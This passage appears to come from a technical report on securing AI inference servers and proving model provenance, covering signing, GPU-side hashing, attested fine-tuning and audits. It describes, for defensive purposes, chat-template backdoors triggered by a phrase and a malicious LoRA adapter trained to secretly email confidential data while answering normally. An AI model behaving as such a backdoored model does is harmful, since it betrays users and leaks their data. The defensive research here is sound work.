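A malicious template can compromise the machine if the inference server gives it access to Python. In April 2026, CERT/CC (2026), which coordinates the handling of security flaws, published such a case in SGLang, another inference server. One SGLang function ran the model's template without a sandbox, which would have blocked its access to the rest of the system. The Hacker News (2026) reported that CERT/CC had received no patch from the developers, and that the llama_cpp_python package and vLLM had related flaws earlier. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists only SGLang versions before 0.5.11 as affected.

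A sandbox fixes that vulnerability, but a sandboxed template can still write the wrong text into the prompt, because templates exist to write text there. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered templates to add hidden instructions whenever a chosen phrase appeared in the user's message. They tested 18 models on four inference engines. Average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% when the phrase was present, though the models worked normally without it. The weights were genuine, and Hugging Face's security scans raised no warning.

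The researchers worked with GGUF, a format that stores the weights, tokenizer settings and template in one file. A hash of the whole file covers the template, but often there is no trustworthy hash to compare it with. Companies usually publish the full-size weights, and volunteers make the compressed GGUF versions that people download. Compression changes the weights, so the original publisher's hash no longer applies.

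The template doesn't need to change during compression, so an operator can compare it with the original even when the weights differ. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that does this, but they warn that it would raise many false alarms because organisations often customise their templates for good reasons. To reduce these alarms, an operator can review each customised template once and add its hash to an approved list. The list could be fairly short, since the 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026 contained only 3,130 distinct templates.

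### Plugins and custom operators

Inference servers also load code that extends them. vLLM looks for plugins among the Python packages on the machine and by default loads all it finds. Triton, NVIDIA's inference server, uses compiled libraries called backends to run different kinds of model, and its Python backend runs a script stored with the model. A malicious plugin can do as much harm as malicious pickle code.

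An operator can limit vLLM to a list of named plugins, but this doesn't check the plugins' contents, so an intruder can replace a plugin and keep its name. If plugins are signed, the server can verify the signature over each plugin's files before loading them. Alternatively, the operator can install all plugins and their dependencies in a measured read-only image.

A custom operator is a smaller addition that performs one mathematical step in a model, such as multiplying two matrices. Developers write custom operators to make a step faster or to add one that PyTorch lacks. They usually compile each one into a library, which the inference server loads when it starts.

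Compiled libraries are easier to check than pickle files. The operating system's kernel recognizes them as executable code when a program loads them, so IMA can check their signatures then. But the kernel treats the operator's GPU code as data to copy across. The library's signature covers this code if it is inside the library file, but whoever runs the server needs a separate rule for GPU code in its own file.

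### GPU kernels compiled on the server

Programs that run on a GPU are called GPU kernels and are unrelated to the operating system's kernel. Many are created only when they are needed. PyTorch can generate GPU kernels for a particular model, GPU and input size, compile them on the machine and store them for reuse. This makes the model faster, but no publisher could have signed the compiled kernels in advance.

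Google Cloud's solution for GPU drivers is to sign them once and put the signed drivers in an image. That is not enough for inference servers, which may compile new GPU kernels whenever a model or its settings change.

One solution is to compile everything beforehand. The operator runs the model on a build machine with the same type of GPU, collects the compiled GPU kernels, signs them or puts them in the measured image, and turns off compilation on the live server. This gives the strongest guarantee, since a verifier can have a reference value for every GPU kernel. But the operator must repeat the work for each type of GPU and after many software updates, and a request of an unexpected size may run slowly or fail.

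The other solution is to measure the compiler and its inputs. If a verifier knows the exact compiler, source code, settings and GPU type, and trusts the machine to have used them, it doesn't need to know the output in advance. It could also repeat the compilation and compare the results, but the compilation may not be reproducible. Some compilers try several versions of a GPU kernel, time them and keep the fastest, so small differences in timing can change which version they keep.

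Measuring the inputs also fails if the server reuses stored GPU kernels without checking where they came from. An intruder who can write to the folder that holds them could replace one, and the server would run the replacement even though the compiler was genuine. The server should therefore start with an empty folder in protected memory, or verify each stored kernel before using it.

### Ascend-CC and the tasks sent to an accelerator

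Even with the right weights and GPU kernels, the server still has to send the accelerator instructions about what to run. In *ASCEND-CC*, Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024) built a check for these instructions into the firmware of Huawei's Ascend 910A, a neural processing unit (NPU) that does much the same job as a GPU. They trust only the NPU and treat everything on the host as hostile, including the driver and PyTorch.

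The host controls the NPU by placing tasks in a queue. Each task contains the memory address of a compiled operator. A hostile host could remove or reorder tasks, point a task at different code, or add one that copies the weights into the answer. Genuine firmware alone doesn't prevent this, because it would carry out the altered tasks correctly.

Ascend-CC detects such changes with message authentication codes (MACs). A MAC works like a signature, except that both sides hold the same secret key. The NPU shares one key, K_M, with the company that provides the model and another, K_D, with the customer who provides the data. For a model with three compiled operators, B1 to B3, the main values are:

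```
M  = MAC(K_M, B1 ‖ B2 ‖ B3)
P1 = MAC(K_D, addresses of B1, B2, B3)
P2 = MAC(K_D, M)
```

The check works as follows:

1. The model provider encrypts the weights and operators, calculates M and sends it to the customer.
2. The host copies the encrypted model to the NPU, fills the task queue and tells the customer the addresses of the operators.
3. The customer calculates P1 and P2 and returns them to the host, which passes them to the NPU.
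4. When the host gives the order to start, the NPU first cuts off the host's access to the model's memory and the queue.
5. The NPU reads the addresses from the tasks in the queue and recalculates P1. If the result differs, it stops.
6. It decrypts the operators at those addresses and recalculates M and P2. If everything matches, it decrypts the weights and runs the model.

A host might lie in step 2 and give the customer a set of addresses that already includes an extra task. P1 would then match in step 5, but the operators at those addresses would not produce M in step 6. Step 4 has to come before the checks, or the host could pass them and then change the queue.

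The encryption also detects changes to the weights. If malicious code on the host altered them during loading, as Sleepy Pickle does, the NPU would not run the model. This protection works only if the provider encrypted clean weights. The provider also has to compile the operators beforehand, because M covers their exact bytes.

Beneath these checks, the NPU accepts only firmware signed by the manufacturer. It derives its keys partly from a measurement of that firmware, so the model provider and the customer can detect an outdated version before they send anything.

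Dhar and colleagues tested a prototype and gave only an informal argument for its security. The slowdown depended on the size of the model. For GPT-Neo, with 125 million parameters, setup took 50% to 71% longer, and a 50-token prompt took 16% longer to process. For Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, the checks and encryption generally added less than 0.1% to the time for each response.

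## Signed models in NVIDIA's catalogue and checks made on the GPU

A root hash or a list of approved files is useful only if its values came from someone trustworthy. An operator who downloads another company's model can get trustworthy values from the publisher through a signature. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in NGC, its online catalogue, since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. NVIDIA calls itself the first major model hub to do this.

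The signatures follow OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that OMS works for any file format and any size of model.

### One signature for a folder of files

A model is usually a folder that contains a tokenizer, settings and several files of weights. If a publisher signed each file separately, an attacker could combine genuine weights from one release with a genuine tokenizer from another, and every signature would pass. OMS avoids this by treating the folder as a unit:

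1. The publisher's software hashes every file.
2. It writes a manifest. As Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains, each entry gives the path to a file and the file's hash.
3. It signs the manifest with the publisher's private key.
4. It saves the manifest and the signature in a separate file, so the model's own files don't change.

For a small model, the result looks like this:

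```
config.json              H(config.json)
tokenizer.json           H(tokenizer.json)
weights-1.safetensors    H(weights-1.safetensors)
weights-2.safetensors    H(weights-2.safetensors)

signature = Sign(private key, manifest)
```

A customer downloads the model, the signature file and NVIDIA's certificate, then runs the open-source tool model-signing. The tool checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the downloaded files and compares the hashes with those in the manifest.

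| What an attacker does | Result |
|---|---|
| Swaps a weights file for another | The file's hash doesn't match the manifest |
| Deletes a file | The manifest lists a file that isn't there |
| Adds a file | The folder contains a file that the manifest doesn't list |
| Exchanges the names of two files | Both hashes appear under the wrong path |
| Edits the manifest to match the altered files | The signature fails |
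| Replaces the whole model and signs it with another key | The check passes unless the customer has specified whose signature to expect |

A single pickle file or Python script added to the folder may be enough to run an attacker's code. IBM's *Signature verification*, the instructions for the company's Granite models, tells users to check that nobody has added, removed or modified any files. It also has the tool skip two items that belong to Git, the program that downloads the folder. The signature doesn't protect anything the tool skips, so an operator should skip as few items as possible and never let the inference server load a file from them.

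### Whose signature it is

Anyone can make a key and sign a model with it, so the customer has to tell the tool whose signature to accept. IBM's command specifies an IBM email address and the login service that verifies it, while NVIDIA's specifies a certificate.

Customers download that certificate from the same NVIDIA catalogue service as the models. An attacker who took over the service could replace the model, signature and certificate together, and a customer who downloaded all three would see the check succeed. A customer who had kept an earlier copy of the certificate would notice the change. An attacker could also target the verification tool, and NVIDIA recommends checking the hash of the tool's package before installing it.

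OMS also lets a publisher sign through Sigstore, the signing service that Tinfoil uses for its releases. The publisher logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore ties the signature to that identity, so the publisher has no long-lived key to guard. According to PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, Sigstore records each signing in a public log, which publishers can watch for signatures they didn't make. Someone who stole the publisher's login could still sign a harmful model, but the signature would appear in the log.

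The signer may not be the company that trained the model. NVIDIA's illustration of the "Signed" badge, for example, shows Meta's Llama 3.1. Customers check the signature with NVIDIA's certificate, so a successful check confirms that NVIDIA published the files. Whether they match the files Meta released depends on how carefully NVIDIA obtained and packaged them.

NVIDIA signs a model just before publishing it. If an insider altered the weights during training or packaging, NVIDIA would sign the altered weights, and every customer's check would succeed. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends signing during training instead, which leaves less time to alter the weights before they are signed. Even then, a model trained on poisoned data gets a valid signature.

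The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, leaves this problem to the customer's judgement. In CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), customers first decide whether they trust the signer, then check the signature. If a signer's claim turns out to be false, customers trust that signer less in future. This limits repeated abuse, but the first customers have no protection beyond the signer's reputation.

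A publisher's signature on the full-precision weights doesn't carry over to the quantized GGUF copies that other people make. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that whoever makes a copy can sign it, but a dishonest person can just as validly sign a backdoored copy. The signature identifies who made the copy but gives no evidence that it came from the original weights. To establish that, a third party would have to repeat the quantization and compare the results, and none of the 198 popular GGUF repositories Liu and Tsai examined recorded everything needed to do so.

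### A file altered between check and use

Suppose an operator downloads a model on Monday, verifies its signature and copies it to shared storage. On Wednesday, an intruder with write access to the storage replaces one of the weights files. On Friday, a server loads the model. The signature file is still genuine and the log still shows Monday's successful check, but the server is using altered weights.

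If the operator had run the check again on Friday, it would have failed. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues recommend checking a model's signature whenever someone uses the model, including as the starting point for another model.

Files can still be changed between a check made just before loading and the loading itself, because the verification tool and the inference server are separate programs that each read the files from disk. At 2 gigabytes a second, the tool needs about 66 seconds to hash 131 gigabytes. The first file can be changed without the tool noticing for around a minute while it hashes the rest, and then until the server reads that file. An intruder's program could watch for this period, swap the file and restore the original after the server has loaded the replacement, so a later check of the disk would find nothing wrong.

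The inference server can close the gap by hashing the bytes in its own memory and then using those same bytes without rereading them from disk. Alternatively, the operating system can check the data on every read, as dm-verity does on Tinfoil's servers.

| Check | Change on Wednesday | Change between Friday's check and loading | Change in GPU memory after loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature, at download only | Missed | Missed | Missed |
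| Signature, again before loading | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| dm-verity, at every read | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Hash on the GPU, after loading | Caught | Caught | Missed unless the check runs again |

The table applies if the operator built the dm-verity tree from files that had just passed the signature check. If the intruder changed a file after the check but before the tree was built, dm-verity would protect the altered version.

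Checking every read takes time. Burke, Sheatsley and colleagues, in *On Scalable Integrity Checking for Secure Cloud Disks*, measured this delay for cloud disks and designed a tree that adapts to how programs use the disk. It raised throughput by up to 2.2 times over the best earlier design. A model server would probably gain less, since it reads each block of the weights about once and in order, which gives the tree little to adapt to.

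### Sentry: hashing weights in GPU memory

Weights that pass a check on disk still have to travel to the GPU. A check after they arrive covers the copy that the GPU will actually use. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, describe a system that does this on NVIDIA GPUs. (It has no connection to the security company of the same name that tested Apple's PCC.)

One argument for checking a model before every use is that insiders can tamper with it after delivery, as an intern did when he sabotaged ByteDance's internal models. But frequent checks on the CPU are slow. Hashing GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. Checking on the CPU also conflicts with GPUDirect, an NVIDIA technology that moves data from storage straight into GPU memory, because the CPU may never handle the weights.

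Each step of an ordinary hash function depends on the result of the step before. A GPU gets its speed from running thousands of operations at once, so it is slow at this. Sentry therefore divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes each block on a separate GPU thread, and combines the results in a Merkle tree. GPT2-XL takes up 8.6 gigabytes in this system, which gives more than a million blocks to hash in parallel.

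PyTorch complicates this by scattering a model's layers across GPU memory, wherever there is room. Gan and Ghodsi tried three ways to deal with it:

| Method | How it works | Extra GPU memory for GPT2-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Coalesced | Copies all the layers into one continuous area, then hashes that | 8,623 MB |
| Per-layer | Builds a separate tree for each layer, then combines the results | 54 MB |
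| In-place | Uses a lookup table to tell each thread where its block is | 54 MB |

The in-place method was usually the fastest and the per-layer method the slowest. But the per-layer method gives a hash for each layer, which an auditor could use to confirm that fine-tuning changed only the intended layers.

Sentry can also combine the blocks with a lattice hash, which adds the hashes together instead of pairing them in a tree. When one block changes, the software can subtract the old hash and add the new one without rehashing the rest of the model. Sentry hashes each block together with its position, because otherwise an attacker could rearrange the blocks without changing the sum.

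Sentry puts the hash of the whole model in a small signed statement in Sigstore's format. Signing this statement on the GPU took about 9 milliseconds.

### How much faster the GPU is

Gan and Ghodsi ran their main tests on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory, and compared it with a 64-core AMD processor. They used five models with 60 million to 1.6 billion parameters. With the in-place method, the GPU was from 11 times (GPT-2 with SHA-256) to 269 times (GPT2-XL with SHA-3) faster than the processor.

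The larger figure partly reflects a slow CPU baseline, because modern CPUs have special instructions for SHA-256 but not for the other functions in the test. With SHA-256, the A6000 was 1.1 to 30 times faster than the CPU, depending on the model and the method. On an A100, a data-centre GPU, hashing GPT2-XL in place with SHA-256 was about 52 times faster than on the CPU.

The CPU baseline also hashed each model as a single stream, which makes poor use of 64 cores. An early description of the model-signing tool, copied by the software index Ecosyste.ms, lists 1.8 seconds to verify a 14-gigabyte model, or 7.8 gigabytes a second. That is more than 20 times the rate of Gan and Ghodsi's slowest CPU result. Nobody ran the two tests side by side, and the files may already have been in memory. Still, a CPU can evidently hash a model much faster than it did in the baseline, so the stronger argument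 for Sentry is that it makes the check on the GPU.

The largest model in the tests is small compared with those on commercial servers. Kimi K2, which Tinfoil packs for its service, takes up 554 gigabytes and needs several GPUs. The researchers also ran GPUDirect in a compatibility mode that still passes data through the CPU's memory, so their timings don't include the full benefit of the direct route.

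### What Sentry still trusts

Sentry defends against an attacker who alters a model on the hub, on its way to the user or on the user's disk. It assumes that the user's machine is uncompromised and that the system of keys and certificates works. The CPU starts each task on the GPU, so an intruder who controlled the operating system could skip the check or report a false result. Gan and Ghodsi suggest running Sentry on GPUs with confidential computing to reduce its dependence on the operating system.

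The design does not cover changes made after loading. It also cannot stop malicious code in a pickle file, because that code runs before the check and may tamper with Sentry. The method is therefore best combined with a data-only format.

Sentry's model hash covers only the weights, so the tokenizer, settings and chat template still need a manifest. NVIDIA's existing signatures wouldn't work with Sentry because they cover hashes of files, while Sentry hashes the layers in GPU memory. A publisher would have to sign Sentry's hash as well. An inference server that converts or merges the weights during loading would have to run the check first, or the hash wouldn't match.

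### A similar design for Intel GPUs

Another framework from 2025 uses SHA-384 to build Merkle trees on Intel GPUs. It is meant for larger installations, where a company may keep thousands of variants of a model. Its designers estimate that a CPU using SHA-256 would need 50 to 100 hours to hash 10,000 variants of 50 gigabytes each.

For a model that spans several GPUs, each GPU hashes its own part, and the GPUs then combine their results into one root hash. The designers calculate that a GPU with 3 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth could hash a terabyte of weights in seconds. But the weights must first reach the GPU, which takes about 31 seconds for a terabyte at the designers' figure of 32 gigabytes a second for the connection, so a faster hash would hardly shorten the startup.

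The framework also aims to detect changes after loading. One sample command checks a running model every 30 seconds, but it would miss an attacker who altered the weights and restored them between two checks. The design's security depends on Intel's TDX processor, the GPU and a secure link between them. That link, TDX Connect, was still a future feature when the designers described it.

Hashing on the GPU prevents tampering between check and use only if the model then runs from the copy that was hashed. The framework's sample code for PyTorch reads a model file, hashes it on the GPU and then reads the file from disk again to load the model. An intruder could swap the file between the two reads, just as with an ordinary signature check. The method for models too large for the GPU's memory has the same weakness, because it loads one piece at a time, hashes it and discards it. The server has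 to fetch every piece again before using it, and nothing checks the second copy.

### How many publishers sign, and who checks

Model signing has some large adopters, but there appears to be no public count of signed models. NVIDIA signs everything it publishes in NGC. IBM signs Granite models but calls the feature experimental and warns that updates may break it. HiddenLayer, a security company that helps lead the signing project, also names Google's model hub, Kaggle, as an adopter. When Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues launched the signing tool in April 2025, they wrote that hubs such as Kaggle and Hugging Face didn't show users whether an uploaded model matched what its developers had trained.

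Someone also has to check the signatures. NGC shows a badge next to signed models, but the badge only indicates that a signature exists. Both NVIDIA and IBM leave verification to the customer, who has to install the tool and run it. There is no public evidence that vLLM, Triton or any other common inference server rejects unsigned models by default. If nobody runs the check, a server can therefore load an altered copy of a signed model without warning.

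An operator can enforce the check with a startup script that verifies the model and launches the inference server only if verification succeeds. On an ordinary server, an administrator could delete the check from the script. A client would notice the deletion if the launch measurement covered the script and the expected signer's identity, as Tinfoil's covers the start command.

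## Fine-tuned models: proving what a changed file came from

Suppose a bank answers customers' questions with a model built from an open base model with 8 billion parameters. The base model's publisher signs each release. Every week the bank fine-tunes the base model (trains it a little further) on recent questions and staff-approved answers, which produces new weights. The publisher's signature is still valid for the base model, but it doesn't cover the new weights, which the publisher has never seen.

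The base model's hash doesn't help either, because even light tuning produces a completely different hash. Someone with both files can compare the weights number by number. But a regulator who has only the hashes can't tell whether the bank adjusted the model slightly, replaced it or added a backdoor.

### What an adapter changes

Companies often fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which is much cheaper than retraining every weight. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the method. It leaves the base weights alone and trains two small matrices, B and A, for each large matrix W that it adapts. *Scaling Sparse Fine-Tuning to Large Language Models* (2024) gives the adapted matrix as:

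```
W' = W + (α/r)BA
```

The rank r determines how small B and A are, and α is a fixed number that scales the change. For a matrix of 4,096 × 4,096 values and a rank of 16, the sizes are:

```
W                  4,096 × 4,096  =  16,777,216 values
B                  4,096 × 16     =      65,536 values
A                  16 × 4,096     =      65,536 values
B and A together                  =     131,072 values
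```

The adapter therefore adds 1/128 as many values as the matrix has, or about 0.8%. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues reduced the file for each tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A company with 100 versions would need about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes.

An inference server can keep the adapter separate and add its effect during each calculation. The base file stays the same, so its hash, its signature and any dm-verity root hash remain valid. The adapter is a new file that needs its own approval.

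The bank can instead merge the adapter by calculating W' once and saving the result, which avoids extra work on each request. Although B and A are small, their product BA has the same dimensions as W, so merging can change every value in the matrix. The merged file fails any check against the base model's hash, and few if any of its blocks would match the original Merkle tree. A quantised file also fails the hash check.

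Hu and colleagues point out that a server can undo a merge by subtracting BA. This works well enough for switching between tasks, but rounding in both steps may leave some of the recovered weights slightly different from the originals. A hash of the weights in GPU memory would then not match. A server that needs to pass such a check should reload the base weights instead.

Doubling α doubles the adapter's effect without changing B or A. α is usually stored in a settings file next to the adapter's weights, so a signature has to cover both files.

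### Adapters that arrive while the server is running

The safest time to load an adapter is at startup, when a measured configuration file can specify it. *LoRA Adapters*, part of the documentation for the vLLM inference server, also describes ways to load one later. If the operator turns on `VLLM_ALLOW_RUNTIME_LORA_UPDATING`, anyone who can reach the relevant address on the server can make the server load an adapter from a given path. With certain plugins, a request that names an unfamiliar adapter makes the server look for it in a local folder or download it from Hugging Face. Another option replaces an adapter with new weights under the same name, so customers who ask for the approved adapter get the replacement.

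vLLM warns against using the setting in production, except in an isolated and fully trusted environment. But some tools depend on it. AIBrix's *Lora Dynamic Loading*, the documentation for software that manages model servers on a cluster, marks the setting as required. NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters* describes a similar feature in Dynamo, its software for running models across many servers, which loads and unloads adapters without a restart. An operator with hundreds of adapters may not want to restart a server for each one.

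Red Hat (2026) showed what a malicious adapter can do by reproducing an attack from the security group originsec. It trained a 35-megabyte adapter for a small Qwen model in about six minutes on one consumer GPU. Of the 270 training examples, 130 taught the model to email confidential drug research to an outsider while giving the user a normal answer. The other 140 taught it to behave normally the rest of the time, including when it sent legitimate emails.

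In the published test, the base model behaved properly on all four prompts. With the adapter loaded, it leaked data on the two prompts with confidential research and behaved normally on the other two. Red Hat then unloaded the adapter, which left the original model running and no file behind. (The email tool was a stand-in that only wrote to a local file.)

The base file was genuine throughout the attack, so checking that file isn't enough. The adapter was in the safetensors format, which doesn't protect against harmful weights. The test used only four prompts on a model with half a billion parameters, so it can't show how reliably the attack would work on a larger model.

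A launch measurement wouldn't reveal an adapter loaded later, but it can show whether runtime loading is on if the measured configuration includes the server's environment settings. The bank should therefore turn runtime loading off and load its weekly adapter at startup.

### Signing each week's result

The simplest approach is for the bank to treat every tuned model as a new release. Each week it merges the adapter, makes a manifest of all the files, signs the manifest with its own key and has the server check the signature before loading. The tools for signing ordinary models work unchanged, however the bank made the weights.

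As with NVIDIA's signatures, a successful check gives no evidence of what happened before the signing. If an intruder replaced the base model with a backdoored copy before the week's training, the server would still accept the fine-tuned model. The bank could add a signed note naming the base model, but the note would only record which model the bank believed it had used.

This may be enough if only the bank relies on the signature and it protects its training system well. A regulator who wants evidence that the bank used an approved base model would still have to trust the bank.

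### Signing the base, the adapter and the combination

If the bank keeps the adapter separate, it can rely on the publisher's signature for the base model and add its own for the adapter. It should also sign a statement that approves the two together:

```
approval = Sign(bank's key, H(base) ‖ H(adapter) ‖ H(settings))
```

Without this statement, a server could load two genuine files that nobody has tested together. An adapter is a change to particular weights. The bank might train it on one version of the base model and accidentally serve it with a later one. If the matrices were the same size, the server could add BA to the new W without an error, but the resulting W' would differ from the one the bank tested. vLLM lets an operator name an adapter's base model, but mainly so that the server can display the name in its list of models.

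The settings matter for the same reason. For models built from many smaller expert networks, vLLM can load adapters in two layouts. In one mode, the operator specifies which layout a file uses, and vLLM doesn't check it. If the operator chooses the wrong layout, the adapter loads without an error but the model gives nonsense answers, even though every signed byte of the adapter is correct.

This approach keeps the bank's weekly work small because the 16-gigabyte base model stays in place with its original signature, and only the adapter and the short approval change. Red Hat recommends identifying each adapter by its hash, keeping it in a private registry, recording its trainer, base model and training data, and signing the result.

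Those records are again the bank's own claims. If an intruder added Red Hat's 130 malicious examples to the week's data, the bank would sign the resulting adapter and approve its use with the base model. The hashes would be correct, and the record would list the right base model.

A verifier can sometimes check a claim about origin by repeating the work. Merging is a short calculation, so anyone with the base model and adapter can redo it with the same software and number format, then compare hashes. Quantisation is harder to repeat because, as Liu and Tsai found, publishers rarely record all the details. Repeating the fine-tuning takes hours, requires the bank's private data and may still give slightly different weights, since calculations on a GPU don't always run in the same order.

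### How PAL\*M records fine-tuning and quantisation

Instead of repeating the work, a verifier can ask for evidence that attested hardware did it. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, describe a system that runs an operation on a model inside a confidential VM and produces a signed record of what went in and what came out. Fine-tuning works as follows:

1. Someone requests the operation, specifies the inputs and provides a challenge value, such as a timestamp, to show when the request was made.
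2. The VM reads the inputs into protected memory and hashes them there, so the host can't swap a file between the hash and its use.
3. The VM trains the model, using a GPU in confidential computing mode.
4. It hashes the tuned model.
5. It puts the operation, the challenge and all the hashes into an attestation report, which Intel's hardware signs together with the VM's launch measurement.
6. A verifier checks the signature, the launch measurement and the GPU's attestation, then compares the hashes with reference values.

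The evidence for the bank's weekly run would contain:

```
H(tuned model)
H(base model)
H(tokenizer)
H(training settings)
H(type of operation)
H(training data)
GPU attestation
```

If training continues from an existing adapter, the evidence includes its hash as well. Quantisation uses the same list, usually without training data.

The regulator can check that the base model's hash is the one its publisher signed and that the data's hash belongs to a dataset the bank's reviewers approved. The bank doesn't have to reveal the customer questions or the tuned weights. However, the regulator needs to know what the program in the VM does, because a program could be written to list the approved dataset but train on another one, and only its launch measurement would reveal this.

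The records can be linked. If the bank fine-tunes the model and then quantises it, the output hash in the first record must equal the input hash in the second:

```
H(base)  --fine-tuning-->  H(tuned)  --quantisation-->  H(quantised)
```

The server then checks that the file it loads has the last hash.

#### Hashing data that training reads in random order

Large training sets don't fit in a VM's memory, so the training program reads records from disk as it needs them. The host controls the disk and could change a record after the VM has hashed the whole dataset, so the VM must hash each record as it reads it. But training programs usually shuffle the data, and an ordinary running hash, such as the TPM's extend rule, gives a different result for each order.

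PAL\*M uses an incremental multiset hash, which doesn't depend on the order. The VM turns each record into a large number and multiplies the numbers together, keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime, q:

```
h(record 1 ‖ 1) × h(record 2 ‖ 2) × h(record 3 ‖ 3)   mod q
```

Reading the records in the order 3, 1, 2 gives the same product as 1, 2, 3. The VM only has to store the running product, however large the dataset is.

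Like Gan and Ghodsi's lattice hash, PAL\*M includes each item's position in its hash, so the host can't rearrange the data undetected. If the VM requests record 2 and the host supplies record 3, the VM calculates h(record 3 ‖ 2). That hash isn't part of the expected product, so the final value doesn't match.

The method works only if the VM reads every record exactly once. Training often goes through the data several times (Red Hat's adapter took five passes), so each pass would need its own product. For operations that use only part of a dataset, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest a Merkle tree.

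The bank may not need any of this, because a week of customer questions would probably fit in memory and the VM could hash the whole set once while loading it.

#### What the evidence costs

The prototype ran on a server with an Intel Xeon Silver 4514Y processor and an NVIDIA H100 NVL GPU with 94 gigabytes of memory. The confidential VM had 32 virtual processors and 128 gigabytes of memory. Chantasantitam and colleagues fine-tuned three models with LoRA on about 52,000 pairs of instructions and answers, and quantised one of them. They ran each test five times and reported the averages:

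| Operation | Model | Time, data in memory | Share due to PAL\*M | Time, data on disk | Share due to PAL\*M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Llama-3.1-8B | 268.8 min | 0.19% | 261.7 min | 1.40% |
| Fine-tuning | Gemma-3-4B | 325.6 min | 0.10% | 369.6 min | 2.09% |
| Fine-tuning | Phi-4-Mini | 169.9 min | 0.17% | 170.5 min | 2.27% |
| Quantisation | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5 min | 4.81% | – | – |

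With the data on disk, the VM took about 2.4 milliseconds to hash each record, or about two minutes for 52,000 records. That is a small part of a run of several hours. Quantisation finishes much sooner, so its 28 seconds of hashing are a larger share of the total time.

The comparison runs also used a confidential VM, so these figures exclude the overhead of confidential computing itself. The researchers summarise the overhead as below 11% for common operations, but they measured 11.24% for a benchmark with data on disk and 11.39% for a chat session. Producing evidence for a single answer took as much as 66% of the total time, mainly because the VM had to hash the entire model first. The bank could reasonably attest every week's tuning, but not each customer's question individually.

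The researchers also checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for ways to attack a formal model of a protocol. The check assumes that Intel's and NVIDIA's hardware works as intended, and the researchers excluded physical attacks and side channels. They tested only models that fit on one GPU and left evidence for training across many machines to future work.

### Proofs that don't depend on trusted hardware

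A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. It relies on mathematics, so a stolen attestation key wouldn't help anyone forge it. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) use such proofs to show that a released model was trained from a public starting model, using a declared training program and a dataset the trainer had committed to. They claim the method is already practical for adapters and similar kinds of fine-tuning.

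*ZKPROV* (2025) proves, layer by layer, that adding a committed set of weight differences to the base model produces the tuned one. It also proves that a recognised authority signed the description of the dataset. Any two models of the same shape have a set of weight differences, so a correct set isn't evidence of training by itself.

The main objection to these proofs is the amount of computation they require. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite an earlier system that took about 15 minutes for one training step of VGG11, an image model much smaller than the bank's. Imamura also considers the proofs impractical for heavy workloads, because more complex calculations take more work to prove. Akgül and colleagues dispute that the proofs are impractical for fine-tuning. For a weekly schedule, attested hardware is currently the safer choice, although the bank's customers then have to trust the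 chip makers.

### What each approach would catch at the bank

The table below assumes that the server checks the approved hashes when it loads the model, and that the regulator compares the evidence from fine-tuning with the approved base model and data.

| What goes wrong | Signing each result | Signing base, adapter and combination | Attesting the fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder changes the finished weights | Caught | Caught | Caught |
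| The server adds the adapter to another base model | Can't happen with a merged file | Caught | Caught only if the server also checks the combination |
| An intruder replaces the base model before training | Missed | Missed, though the server still loads the approved base | Caught |
| An intruder changes the data after its approval | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| The approved data already contains malicious examples | Missed | Missed | Missed |
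| Harmless data weakens the model's safeguards | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The bank can combine the approaches by attesting the training run, signing the resulting adapter, and signing an approval for using that adapter with its base model. A customer would then need to check only the signed approval, while the regulator could examine the full record. The signature on an old approval remains valid after the bank replaces the adapter, so the bank also needs a way to withdraw approvals.

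### Test results for secret weights

None of these records includes evidence of how the tuned model behaves. Imamura's *Attestable Audit* (October 2026) covers secret weights as well as secret source code. If the inference server is open source, the bank could use the method to prove test results to customers who can't see the weights.

1. The bank gives the weights to an auditing program in a confidential VM with an attested GPU. The program is public, so customers can calculate its measurement for themselves.
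2. The program hashes the weights and runs a benchmark, such as a test of resistance to prompt injection, in which hidden instructions try to take control of the model.
3. The hardware signs a report with the hash, the test configuration and the scores.
4. The bank's live server, in another confidential VM, hashes the weights it loads and includes the hash in its own attestation.
5. A customer verifies both reports and compares the two hashes.

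The customer can trust the hash in the server's attestation because the launch measurement and the IMA log identify the server's code, which is open to inspection. If the hashes match, the scores apply to the weights on the live server.

This fails if the server hashes only the base model and then adds an adapter. The scores would apply to the base model, while customers would be talking to the tuned one. The bank therefore has to audit the base and adapter together, and the server has to report both hashes.

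Each week's model needs a new audit. The same report can be used for any number of servers, since it records a finished test and doesn't depend on when a customer connects. But if the chip maker withdraws trust in the firmware that the auditing VM ran on, the report becomes invalid and the bank has to repeat the test on updated hardware. Imamura also recommends that a neutral company host the auditing program, because the bank benefits from good scores and could physically tamper with its own machine.

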